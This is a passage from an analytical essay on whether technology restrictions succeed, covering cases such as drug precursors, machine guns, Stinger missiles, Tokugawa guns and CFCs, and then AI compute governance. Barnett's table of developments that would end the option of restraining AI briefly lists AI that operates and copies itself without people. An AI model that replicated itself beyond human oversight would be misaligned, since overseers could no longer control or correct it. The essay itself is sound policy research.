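The Czech Republic, where small producers had also dominated the market, had a similar experience. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved after the country regulated precursors, and concluded that such rules do not necessarily suppress the market. The rules removed the weaker competitors, because a small producer who depends on the local pharmacy has to stop when it refuses to sell, while a large criminal organisation can buy chemicals in bulk in another country.

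The restriction on supply failed first. Other sources replaced the two closed companies and brought the price back down within four months.

### Machine guns in the United States

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934, after gangsters had used machine guns in several notorious murders. People could still buy the guns, but they had to apply to the federal government, register the weapon and pay a $200 tax, about the price of a new Thompson submachine gun. Lickenbrock (2026) writes in *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* that applicants also had to supply fingerprints and a photograph and pass an enhanced background check. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) now keeps the register, and possessing an unregistered machine gun is a felony.

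The tax limited access by making the guns more expensive, but its effect wore away because Congress never raised it. By 1986 inflation had cut its real value by nearly 90%. The firearms writer Iannamico describes owners of $125 Sten guns, a wartime British design, adding the $200 tax they had paid to the resale price. The tax still mattered to buyers of such cheap guns, but by then it was a minor expense for buyers of more expensive ones.

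In 1986 Congress stopped the growth of the civilian stock of machine guns. Under federal regulations (eCFR), ATF has approved the making and registration of new machine guns since 19 May 1986 only for government bodies. Civilians could keep the guns already registered and sell them to one another. Manufacturers who knew the deadline was coming worked overtime to make and register as many as they could. According to Iannamico, prices doubled overnight when the freeze began.

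The article *182,619*, in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, takes its title from an official count of the machine guns that civilians can still buy and sell. It compares this with an estimate of about 250,000 in 1986, though that estimate may have been too high. ATF's *National Firearms Act Registered Weapons by State* (2021) lists a larger total, 741,146, because the register also includes machine guns that ordinary civilians cannot buy, such as those that manufacturers and dealers keep for sales to the police.

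The Boise Gun Club puts the price of an M16 rifle at about $1,200 in 1986 and $25,000 to $40,000 in 2024, an increase of about seven- to twelvefold after inflation. A gun club is not an authority on prices, but the price clearly rose. Most controls weaken as production gets cheaper, but here manufacturing costs had no effect on the price because nobody could legally add to the stock. The freeze kept almost everyone without a large sum to spend out of the legal market, and it became more effective each decade.

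The register worked well for people who were willing to use it. Murders with lawfully registered machine guns have been extremely rare. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the price, the background checks, or the low likelihood that a collector who owns a $30,000 rifle would commit a robbery. Illegal conversion was always possible, but for a long time the police found little of it. NPR's *6 major takeaways from the ATF's first report in 20 years* reports that ATF counted 814 recovered conversion devices from 2012 to 2016.

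A conversion device makes a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. US law treats the device as a machine gun even before anyone installs it, so the new supply did not depend on a gap in the law. CBS News' *ATF targets rise of "swift links," illegal gun conversion devices* describes the devices as small and cheap. The guns they fit are legal, and Americans own tens of millions of them. People who want automatic fire no longer need one of a fixed number of registered weapons, and inspectors cannot learn about the converted ones from the register.

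Recoveries jumped to 5,454 in the five years from 2017 to 2021, according to NPR. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives a different count, of devices that police recovered and then submitted for tracing: 658 in 2019, 148 in 2020, 1,542 in 2021, 2,924 in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. The fall in 2020 probably reflects reporting more than crime.

ATF attributes the rise partly to police officers getting better at recognising the devices. According to CBS News, it also added a separate category for them in 2023, which makes comparison with earlier years harder. ATF's *Firearms Trace Data* for 2024 counts 36 conversion devices in Massachusetts, but warns that traced guns are not a random sample of those used in crime.

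City figures still suggest that the spread is real. Chicago's police recovered 81 devices in 2020 and 604 in 2024, according to ATF. The campaign group Everytown (2025) found a sevenfold rise over the same period in the seventeen cities that had reported figures every year. It also counted more than 1,100 recoveries across 28 cities in 2024. Better training would also raise these counts, but it is unlikely to explain nearly all of a sevenfold rise across seventeen cities.

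Everytown also reports that police recoveries of homemade guns from the kit company Polymer80 fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024, after lawsuits and new regulation. Everytown took part in that campaign and has an interest in its success, but the contrast with conversion devices is plausible, because Polymer80 was a single company that officials and litigants could find, while the makers of conversion devices include people with 3D printers at home. ATF found several of the devices in the basement of a Wisconsin man it was investigating for making and selling guns.

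Other parts of the 1934 Act have also lost political support. In 2025 Congress abolished the $200 tax on silencers, short-barrelled rifles and some other weapons, but kept it for machine guns. In August 2026 a Texas judge ruled that the registration rules for those items were invalid without the tax (Durkin Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*). The ruling covered only the parties to the case, but on 9 October the government stopped enforcing the rules against anyone. Machine guns are still subject to the full requirements (ATF, 2026).

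Restoring the rules for silencers would not undo the effects of sales made without registration. Lickenbrock, who writes for an Everytown website, reports that about 6.9 million silencers were on the register and that one retailer planned to ship to 30,000 dealers. Each sale without registration adds a silencer that the government will be unable to trace to an owner. ATF has warned that if enforcement resumes, those silencers could become contraband, and that federal law generally gives their owners no way to register them afterwards.

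The restriction on machine guns held for about eighty years before it began to weaken, first because a cheap substitute became available. Silencer controls first weakened when they lost political support.

### Stinger missiles in Afghanistan

A Stinger is a shoulder-fired missile that homes in on the heat of an aircraft. From 1986 the CIA supplied them to the mujahideen, the Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet occupation. After Soviet forces left in 1989, the US government feared that terrorists would use the leftover missiles against airliners, so it offered to buy them back. It could only offer money because it had no authority over the owners, who were armed commanders in a country with hardly any working government.

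Even the number of missiles supplied is uncertain. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001) puts it at about 1,000, with some 500 left in 1989. An analyst who spoke to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL discussed a figure of 2,000, but doubted that all of the missiles had reached the fighters. The CIA had sent them through Pakistan, and Pakistani handlers may have kept some.

Accounts of the buyback differ on prices as well. The website Rare Historical Photos, not a strong source, describes a $55 million programme that began in 1990 and aimed to buy about 300 missiles, or about $183,000 each. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn gives a price of $65,000 in the early 1990s, including the middleman's commission. At that price, $55 million would have bought about 850 missiles. Perhaps the programme had large overheads, it paid more in later years, or one of the figures is wrong.

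The number recovered is also unclear. According to Rare Historical Photos, the United States collected most of the Stingers it had delivered, but about 600 were still missing in 1996. That figure contradicts StrategyPage's estimate that only 500 had survived to 1989, but 600 missing is possible if the CIA supplied 2,000. Because the programme was secret, outsiders have no good way to choose between these accounts.

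The United States stopped buying Stinger missiles while the Taliban were in power and resumed after the attacks of September 2001. Dawn reports that it then recovered 26 missiles at $120,000 each and that more than 200 were still missing. The Associated Press' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles* reports that Afghanistan's intelligence service later offered to buy Stingers whether or not they worked, but that the government did not disclose the price.

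StrategyPage concludes that the purchases of the early 1990s "just drove up the Stinger price on the black market". That is too harsh if they removed several hundred missiles, but a price rise was to be expected. An owner sells only when the offer exceeds the value of keeping the missile for protection, prestige or another buyer. Once the CIA started paying well, every owner learned that a Stinger was worth a lot of money, and those who expected a better offer had a reason to wait. Governments that buy back guns at home usually avoid this problem by making it illegal to keep them after a deadline, but the CIA could not credibly threaten Stinger owners with legal penalties.

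The buyers could inspect the missiles they were offered but had no way to find the rest, some of which reached other countries. Washington Monthly (2021) cites a 2013 report that some of the missing Stingers had reached the black market and terrorists. It also mentions about a dozen leaked military reports of possible heat-seeking missile attacks on coalition aircraft in Afghanistan, though these do not establish that the missiles were Stingers.

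More of the missing Stingers may have stopped working from age than were bought back. StrategyPage expected their batteries to be dead by 2001. Jim O'Halloran, who edited a reference work on air defence systems, told RFE/RL that any missiles left from the 1980s were probably too old and unreliable to use. Their owners could not get new parts from the manufacturer, so the missiles became less dangerous each year even though the United States could neither find nor seize them.

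Detection failed first, well before the buyback began. The CIA had passed the missiles through intermediaries without tracking who ended up with them, and it never learned how many it needed to buy.

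## Whether history shows that bans only postpone

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, a post on his blog The Technium, the American technology writer Kevin Kelly argues from failed prohibitions that a ban can delay a technology but never eliminate it. Other researchers, who have collected long lists of technologies that people gave up or held back, are more hopeful about restriction. Both sides chose their cases in ways that bias their conclusions.

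### Kelly's argument

Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of the last 1,000 years, by which he means an official order against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. He found about 40. His argument has four premises:

1. Large-scale prohibitions are rare and hard to enforce.
2. They last little longer than an accepted technology normally takes to become obsolete. The few that lasted for centuries date from times when technology changed slowly. Ming China banned ocean-going ships for three centuries, and Italy banned silk reeling for 200 years.
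3. Prohibitions have become shorter as technology has sped up. Kelly supports this with a chart that plots how long each ban lasted against the year it began.
4. A technology that one country bans thrives in another and eventually comes back.

He concludes that prohibitions "are in effect postponements".

The rarity of bans is weak evidence that they fail, because most inventions frighten nobody and governments have little reason to ban them. Kelly also leaves open whether the 40 bans worked while they lasted, which he calls a much harder question.

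The second premise partly undermines the conclusion. A ban that lasts until a machine is obsolete has covered the whole period in which most people would have wanted one. It has completely succeeded against that machine, unless a newer one produces the same effect and falls outside the ban.

A more serious problem is that the chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began ten years before Kelly drew the chart could appear on it only if it had lasted less than ten years, whereas a medieval ban could appear after lasting for centuries. The chart would therefore slope downwards even if bans had not become shorter.

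Suppose that four bans began in each of the years 1800, 1900, 1950 and 1990, and that in every group one ban lasts 5 years, one 20, one 80 and one 200. The average is 76 years in each group, so nothing has changed over time. Someone who drew Kelly's chart in 2005 would get these figures:

| Year the bans began | Bans that had ended by 2005 | Their average length |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4 of 4 | 76 years |
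| 1900 | 3 of 4 | 35 years |
| 1950 | 2 of 4 | 12.5 years |
| 1990 | 1 of 4 | 5 years |

Statisticians avoid this error by using survival analysis, which counts each unfinished case for as long as they have observed it. In the example, this method gives the correct proportions. Four of the 16 bans ended after 5 years, so 75% lasted longer. By 2005, nine bans had reached the 20-year mark and three of them ended there, which leaves 75% × 6/9 = 50%. Four had reached 80 years and two of those ended there, which leaves 50% × 2/4 = 25%.

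Bans may have become shorter, but Kelly's chart can't establish that. Short bans from the Middle Ages are less likely to have left records, which would make early bans look longer on average than they were.

The sample also mixes bans with very different aims. France banned machine-made cotton fabric to protect rural household businesses, and Kelly accepts that such bans can achieve their goals in the short term. A government may be content to let the machines in after protecting weavers' incomes for a generation, but it usually wants a ban on a deadly poison to be permanent, so the two bans need different tests of success.

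Kelly's fourth premise is strongest for local bans. If only one country bans a useful machine, its neighbours will probably adopt it and that country will then face pressure to follow. The premise is weaker for a worldwide ban such as the Montreal Protocol, under which illegal CFC production stayed far below the old level.

Also, no existing ban could refute the claim that bans only postpone, since any ban might end one day. Kelly is right that the knowledge usually survives, so a ban lasts only if somebody keeps enforcing it or demand disappears. But he also notes that some people, such as the Amish, find a delay useful enough, and a delay of fifty years may be all a government needs.

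### Technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas surveys cases of restraint in an essay on Verfassungsblog and thinks the historical record is better than most people expect. The essay's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. In England, inventors and investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has also compiled a working list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation.

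Few of these would have appeared in Kelly's survey, because most involved no public prohibition. A weapon that a state abandons may leave only a secret file, and historians who find it may assume the weapon would never have worked. Maas therefore thinks even a long list probably understates how often people have held back.

But collecting examples of restraint creates the opposite bias to Kelly's. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts searches for likely cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology because of harm to others, and then studies them. Nobody counts the cases in which people gave in, so the project can show how resistance happens but not how often.

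The group has investigated three cases in detail. The overview in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, airships and several kinds of weapon only as plausible cases that it has not investigated. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the three:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet artificially might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented the experiments it would need.
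- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers could have tested covid vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, but ethics boards rarely allow this. The first such trial of a covid vaccine came after regulators had already approved several vaccines.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.

Korzekwa mainly questions whether those who held back were strongly tempted. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from earlier vaccines, but it is unclear how much of that a drug company could have kept. Restraint is less impressive if the gains would have gone to other people.

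The three cases also differ in how far the technology had spread. Nobody had deliberately cooled the planet, and researchers ran only about 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. Nuclear power was already in wide use, so it is the closest of the three to restricting a technology after it has spread. Even so, American regulation mostly stopped the industry's growth rather than closing existing plants, and nuclear power has supplied about 20% of American electricity since the late 1980s.

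Jeffrey Heninger, who did the three case studies, accepts this limit. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (Heninger, 2023), he argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation, because other countries can copy a technology once the designs and skills exist. He adds that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also cites American nuclear power, along with medicine and housing, as evidence that societies can impede progress, but these examples too mostly concern new supply.

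Nuclear power shows one way a restriction can do more than postpone a technology. Each doubling of a product's total output usually cuts its cost by a roughly constant fraction. If that fraction is 20%, ten doublings reduce the cost to about 11% of its original level (0.8^10). A restriction that stops production after three doublings leaves it at about 51% (0.8^3), nearly five times as high. Korzekwa reports that nuclear plants followed the usual pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced construction and the experience gained from it. Costs then rose, and nuclear power remains uncompetitive in many places.

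This works only if the restriction covers most of the world's production, because foreign manufacturers learn too. Korzekwa is very unsure how far this applies to AI, since developers may be able to make dangerous systems more capable without deploying them widely.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Optimists and pessimists both cite Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. Kelly says Japan banned guns for one century, while Maas says it banned them for 250 years. Most historians of Japan now reject the claim that guns were banned.

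The popular version of how Japan gave up guns comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. *A Giant Step Back*, a review by Watt (1979), summarises it. Portuguese sailors brought guns to Japan in 1543, and by 1575 one army could take 10,000 gunners into battle. The samurai, who had spent their careers mastering the sword, resented peasants who could learn to shoot quickly. From 1603 the rulers made gun manufacture a state monopoly and allowed very little production, and the Japanese gradually stopped using guns until American warships arrived in 1853. Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology. Watt doubted that the example of a feudal country, closed to the world and at peace, could prove this.

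*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reports that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s because village records contradict it. In 1745, the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns for hunting, and by 1836 they had 586. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the local warriors owned only 200. An order of 1588 told villagers to surrender their weapons, including guns, but officials mostly used it to take swords, which marked a warrior's rank. After a major uprising in 1637–38, a lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

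The authorities controlled who could have a gun and what for. Domains kept registers, and villages decided who could use the guns. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish. Villagers shot at boar and deer but rarely at people, even during protests, and lords generally did not fire on protesters. Enomoto attributes this restraint to harsh punishment, an informal understanding between lords and villagers, and a government that made self-defence less necessary.

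Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, likewise describes guns as common in the period, used by some owners as tools and by others as symbols of rank. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 were in circulation. The shogunate began restricting gunsmiths in 1607, but production in Sakai, a leading centre, rose from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to 2,500 in the 1660s, then fell to 500 or fewer by about 1700. Under Perrin's account, production should have collapsed much earlier.

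Historians still disagree about why gunmaking declined in Japan. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes Peter Lorge, who thinks peace made guns irrelevant, and Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate deliberately ended their manufacture. Peace probably explains much of the fall in demand, but some lords still wanted guns. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade and set up a hidden gun works that operated until the nineteenth century.

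Tokugawa Japan's rulers rationed guns. They limited production and use for about 260 years, but they did not remove guns from society or fully control the supply.

Japan did take most guns away from civilians after its defeat in the Second World War. Enomoto reports that the Allied occupation ordered the police to collect weapons, and that American troops searched homes. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had confiscated more than 800,000 handguns, machine guns and rifles. An ordinance that June banned civilian guns, with exceptions such as licensed hunting weapons, and the general ban is still in force. This is much better evidence that a government can withdraw a technology after it has spread, although few governments have the powers of an occupying army. The ban would not appear on Kelly's chart because it has not ended.

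### Nine cases compared

The table compares Tokugawa Japan with the eight cases from the two previous sections. The cost column lists the main changes in what users had to pay, including changes the restriction caused.

| Case | What the authorities controlled | Direction of cost | Result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor uranium | Fresh fuel and the return of used fuel | Enrichment became cheaper but still needs an industrial plant | 111 reactors and isotope plants converted or closed | 48 years so far |
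| Smallpox virus | Laboratory stocks | Safe storage became dearer; DNA synthesis became cheaper | Official holders fell from 75 to 2 | 42 years so far with two holders |
| CFCs | Production and trade | Cheap to make; a US tax raised the price | Reported production almost ended | 30 years so far in rich countries, 16 in developing ones |
| Amateur radio | Transmitting | Fell | Licensed use continued | 114 years so far |
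| Encryption | Exports | Fell | Weak products persisted for years, but free software spread | About 50 years |
| Methamphetamine chemicals | Two suppliers | Drug price tripled, then recovered | Temporary fall in use | 4 to 18 months |
| Machine guns | Registration, then new civilian supply | Legal guns became dearer; conversion devices are cheap | Legal stock stayed small, but illegal conversions spread | About 80 years before it weakened |
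| Stinger missiles | Leftover missiles, through purchase | Buyback price rose | Unknown share recovered | Lasting for the missiles recovered |
| Tokugawa guns | Manufacture and use | Rose as supply shrank | Guns stayed common under licence | About 260 years |

Some controls survived even as the technology became cheaper. Radio sets and encryption both fell in price, but radio licensing lasted while most encryption controls did not. Inspectors could detect a transmitter however cheap it was, whereas the limit on the length of encryption keys made sense only while computing was expensive. The freeze on machine guns even raised the price of legal ones.

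Controls also failed without any long-term fall in cost, as they did with methamphetamine chemicals and Stinger missiles.

The table cannot show how often restrictions succeed. It includes four cases because the controls worked, four because they failed or wore away, and Japan because people argue about it. Anyone could pick four successes and four failures from 100 restrictions whether the true success rate was 5% or 95%. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of restrictions compiled without regard to outcome, including obscure ones and those still in force.

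Judging whether bans only postpone also requires agreeing on what counts as success and when a restriction ends. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) dates the end of the American munitions rules on private encryption to 1996, but many export limits lasted until 2000. The choice of end date matters much more for the machine-gun rules, which have been law for 92 years but began to limit the supply of automatic weapons less effectively about a decade ago.

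## The conditions that decide whether restriction is feasible

Eight conditions explain much of why some historical controls lasted and others failed. They come from those same cases, so it helps to test them on others. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) examines governments' attempts to keep nuclear, space, defence and computing technology from other countries. Goswami works at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, and draws most heavily on India's experience. The table's examples of rare earths, North Korean chips and Indian nuclear technology come from this study.

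A case strains a condition if the control held without it or failed despite it.

| Condition | What to check | A case that supports it | A case that strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chokepoint stays scarce | How long a new supplier would need to start production | Reactor uranium: enrichment takes an industrial plant | Rare earths: China dominated supply, but Japan cut its dependence within five years |
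| Holders are few enough to count | Whether a list of holders exists, and how many it misses | Smallpox: 75 known laboratories | Amateur radio: nobody had counted the transmitters, but licensing lasted |
| Someone can detect use or production | What share of violations inspectors would find, and how soon | CFC-11: air measurements exposed illegal production | Smallpox: forgotten vials lay in a storeroom for decades, but the consolidation held |
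| The stock runs out or wears out | How much drops out each year without new supply | Stinger missiles: the missing ones aged | Machine guns: they last for decades, but the freeze still limited legal ownership |
| Legitimate users have a replacement | Whether it does the same job at a price they will pay | South Africa's smallpox stocks: DNA fragments were enough for diagnosis | Radio in 1917: amateurs shut down with nothing to use instead |
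| People who are cut off have no easy substitute | The cost, skill and time that the best other route takes | Advanced chips: North Korea cannot make them and relies on smuggled old ones | Encryption: PGP was free, but most people kept using weak commercial products |
| The economy depends little on the technology | Who would lose income, and how much | Encryption: companies that were losing sales helped to end the controls | CFCs: a large industry gave them up |
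| The places where supply could move agree to the control | Which possible producers have not joined | Methamphetamine: production moved to Mexico | Nuclear technology: the main exporters cooperated, but India built its own industry |

### How one condition can make up for another

The controls on reactor uranium met nearly all eight conditions, but other controls lasted while meeting fewer. The explanation starts with the three ways someone can keep access, which are holding on to old stock, buying new supply and finding a substitute. An authority that restricts access by closing these sources has to close all three. If it closes each one to 80% of users, independently of the others, only 51% of users (0.8^3) lose access altogether.

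Detecting use avoids this problem because it works wherever the equipment came from, as it did with radio transmitters. This makes detection the most versatile of the eight conditions. But it only works if there is enough time to act between the first sign of use and the harm. An inspector could spend weeks tracking down a transmitter that was causing interference, but detecting a bomb when it explodes is too late to prevent the damage.

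Restriction can work even when a technology has too many holders to count, if its supply has a chokepoint and the existing stock runs down. Nobody could have visited every refrigerator owner, but only a few companies made CFCs, and the refrigerators eventually wore out. Penalties and patriotism sustained the wartime shutdown of amateur radio even though operators had no substitute, but only for about two and a half years.

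Goswami points out that countries that control almost all of a supply chain need less agreement from others. Market share is a poor measure of that control, though. When China restricted exports of rare earths to Japan in 2010, its strength came less from its deposits than from its skill in processing them and its willingness to accept the pollution. Japan responded by developing recycling and alternative materials, and later found other suppliers. Goswami suggests that governments should attempt complete denial only when they and their partners control some minimum share of world capacity. He uses 70% as an illustration and says the real figure has to come from evidence in each case. The time a newcomer needs to start production is probably a better test than share of capacity.

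Of the obstacles to restriction, a readily available substitute is the hardest to compensate for. Inconvenience may deter casual users, but only detection that also catches use of the substitute does much to hinder determined users.

### When a country can build its own

How easy it is to find a substitute depends on who is looking for it. Goswami therefore considers both sides of a control. For the supplier countries imposing it, he asks how much of the supply chain they hold and how well they cooperate. For the target, he asks how strong its own research is and whether it has other partners. He expects denial to work best when the suppliers are strong on both counts and the target is weak on both.

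India's nuclear programme shows that a country with a strong research base can keep developing a technology under a nearly complete blockade. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian research reactor meant for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. India then spent decades and a great deal of money learning to make its own fuel and reactors. In 2008 the United States agreed to resume civil nuclear trade, which Goswami regards as an admission of defeat. That is right if the aim was to stop India, but India had tested a device before the group existed, and the controls still made the rest of its programme much slower and more expensive.

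Goswami goes further and argues that denying a country technology can leave it stronger. His best evidence is India's space programme, which had to develop its own launch vehicles and now competes in the market for cheap satellite launches. His supercomputing example is much weaker. The United States restricted sales after India's nuclear tests in 1998, but India did not start its National Supercomputing Mission until 2015. The 17-year gap makes it hard to tell whether denial sped up the development of substitutes. The mission has since installed 37 machines, with about half their content produced in India, and one of the leading machines ranked 75th in the world.

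Some of his other ratings also oversimplify. He calls the denial of nuclear technology to Iraq in the 1980s a complete success, but Iraq bought much of its equipment from Western companies and was also short of skilled people. He dismisses the encryption controls of the 1990s as mostly posturing, but they kept many ordinary customers on weak products for years. He chose each case to illustrate a combination of conditions, so the study can't show how often restriction succeeds under each combination.

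Two of Goswami's observations fit the other historical cases well. Controls last longer on technologies that change slowly, such as uranium enrichment, than on fast-moving ones such as computing. Countries also find it easier to agree on controls for a technology with an obvious military use than for one that their civilian industries need. AI is hard to restrict for both reasons, because it changes quickly and civilian industries need it. Goswami expects controls on AI to be less effective than controls on chips, partly because one company can undo a government's policy. After Meta's Llama weights became public in 2023, no government could get them back.

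### Who lobbies for and against a restriction

Economic dependence matters mainly because people who would lose money from a restriction try to prevent it. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) models a related contest, in which the producers of an old technology seek legal barriers against a new one. In the model, the producers win only if the new technology is not much better, if so few firms make the old one that they earn large profits from it, and if legislators risk little by helping them.

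In the model, a barrier raises the cost of the new technology from *a* to *a* + *τ*. Buyers still switch to it if

*d* × (*a*/(*a* + *τ*))^*α* ≥ 1,

where *d* measures how much more productive the new technology is and *α*, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly output rises as a firm uses more of it. If the barrier doubles the cost and *α* is 0.5, it can hold back only a technology with *d* below 1.41. Anything better spreads anyway.

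A barrier that would work still has to get through the legislature. The old producers must offer legislators at least

2*b*(1 − *β*) + *S*.

Here *b* is the value of one term in power, and *β* reflects the chance of staying in power after passing the barrier. The 2 is the number of terms still to come, and *S* is the cost of getting around courts and other institutions. Where voters punish such deals and courts enforce the law, the price may exceed everything the producers could earn from the barrier.

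Nineteenth-century China fits the model. Railways were only moderately better than water transport, and boat owners obstructed them, as did officials who profited from sending rice by canal. By the end of the century China had 829 km of track, while Portugal, with about a hundredth of the area, had almost three times as much.

To test the idea more widely, Comin and Hobijn used data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries, going back to 1788. They could not measure lobbying directly, so they reasoned that if lobbying matters, democracy and effective courts should do more to speed up technologies that compete with a close predecessor than those that don't. They found this pattern, although the result for courts disappeared in some checks. They estimate that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation between countries in the spread of technologies with a close predecessor.

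Comin and Hobijn assume in their model that by the third and last period, the new technology has become cheap enough to be adopted despite the barrier. The model therefore offers no independent support for the view that barriers only delay a technology.

Once a technology has spread, its own producers have profits to defend. The model's logic suggests that a few large producers will strongly oppose a restriction unless they can make money from the replacement. DuPont had a lot to lose from a ban on CFCs, but it could also sell the substitutes. AI companies that sell hosted models would lose from a limit on training new ones, but they might gain from a limit on open-weight models, which compete closely with their own. An AI company's support for a restriction is therefore weak evidence that the restriction serves the public.

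### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraining AI

Governments may want to restrict AI later even if they see no reason to do so now. Barnett's plan for doing so would cap training compute and monitor chips, and he identifies fifteen developments that would make the plan much harder or impossible to carry out.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | Continued progress in algorithms; new AI methods, including running models for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can operate and copy itself without people |
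| Difficult to reverse (6) | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small clusters; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
| Reversible (4) | Ways of cheating chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

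The ratings are Barnett's judgements, but they follow a sensible pattern. The five in the top group mostly involve knowledge or files, which people can copy and cannot verifiably destroy. The middle group is mostly things that have scattered or become entrenched. The rating "difficult" covers both chips in a few hidden sites, which a government could in principle find given enough political will, and chips spread widely across the world, which Barnett thinks might be beyond recovery.

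The four reversible developments depend on decisions that governments could change. Inspectors who no longer trust the monitoring of chips could demand full access to the computations running on them. Leaders who refuse inspection today might accept it if they came to fear a race towards catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties, despite their deep distrust of each other.

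A reversible development can still have permanent results. Barnett also maps how the fifteen developments affect one another, and eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates two of those eight as reversible: states refusing inspection and ways of cheating chip monitoring. If states refuse inspection for five years and then relent, someone may have trained the model in the meantime. His definition of such a model includes AI that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor, even if it could do little direct harm itself.

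The plan depends heavily on the chip supply being concentrated. A handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of specialised memory and of the lithography machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so the supply could stay concentrated for some time. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

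He recommends export controls on chip-making equipment and built-in mechanisms that report a chip's location. He would also limit small buyers' purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing over the internet instead. Renting gives a small company much the same computing power, but the provider can cut off access more easily than anyone could take back a chip kept in the company's own office.

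Chips meet some of the eight conditions much better than others. They are scarce and mostly countable, but the economy increasingly depends on them, and better algorithms substitute for them. A scarce chip supply therefore delays wider access, and the length of the delay depends on the pace of research.

### Whether to act before the danger is clear

Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return for any of these developments. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before developers train it, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous progress on its own. Because governments might recognise the point of no return only after passing it, he concludes that they should act early.

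Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restraint, so he has more reason to look for the dangers of waiting than for the drawbacks of acting. An unknown threshold is also an awkward basis for policy, because it would justify acting early at any date, and governments could not tell whether they had acted too soon or were already too late.

Early restrictions can also weaken the chokepoint they rely on. Goswami predicts that American controls will seriously hold back China's production of advanced chips for about three to five years, but will also push China to build an industry that can meet most of its needs by 2030. His evidence that countries grow stronger when they are denied technology is mixed. Still, a country that fears losing its supply has more reason to invest in its own, and a second supply chain outside the agreement would make any later restriction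 harder. Pushing small buyers towards rented computing creates a different problem by giving a few large companies power over everyone else's work.

Barnett responds to the general worry about cost by proposing measures well short of a halt. Governments would count chips, protect whistleblowers and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. Waiting would make restriction harder, because more investors and users depend on continued progress each year. On this argument, counting and reporting seem worth doing. They cost little, a government can drop them if the danger doesn't appear, and they give a rival much less reason to build its own supply than an export ban does. The case for early export controls is more finely balanced.

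### When every condition fails

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a case in which none of these measures would work. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The bombs that followed needed material that is very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered "easy nukes", which anyone could set off by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

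Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would also discover it independently. Confiscating the materials would be no easier, because civilisation cannot do without metal, broken glass would lie around for years, and some people would hide their batteries.

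None of the eight conditions is met here. The materials have many suppliers, everyone already has them, and they last. Ordinary users have no substitute for them, but an attacker can replace one source of glass or current with another. The whole economy depends on them, any country outside an agreement could supply them, and the first clear sign that someone had used them might be the explosion.

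Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and international government become far stronger than they are now. By devastation he means destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He does not claim that a technology with this effect exists, and he considers the question open, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

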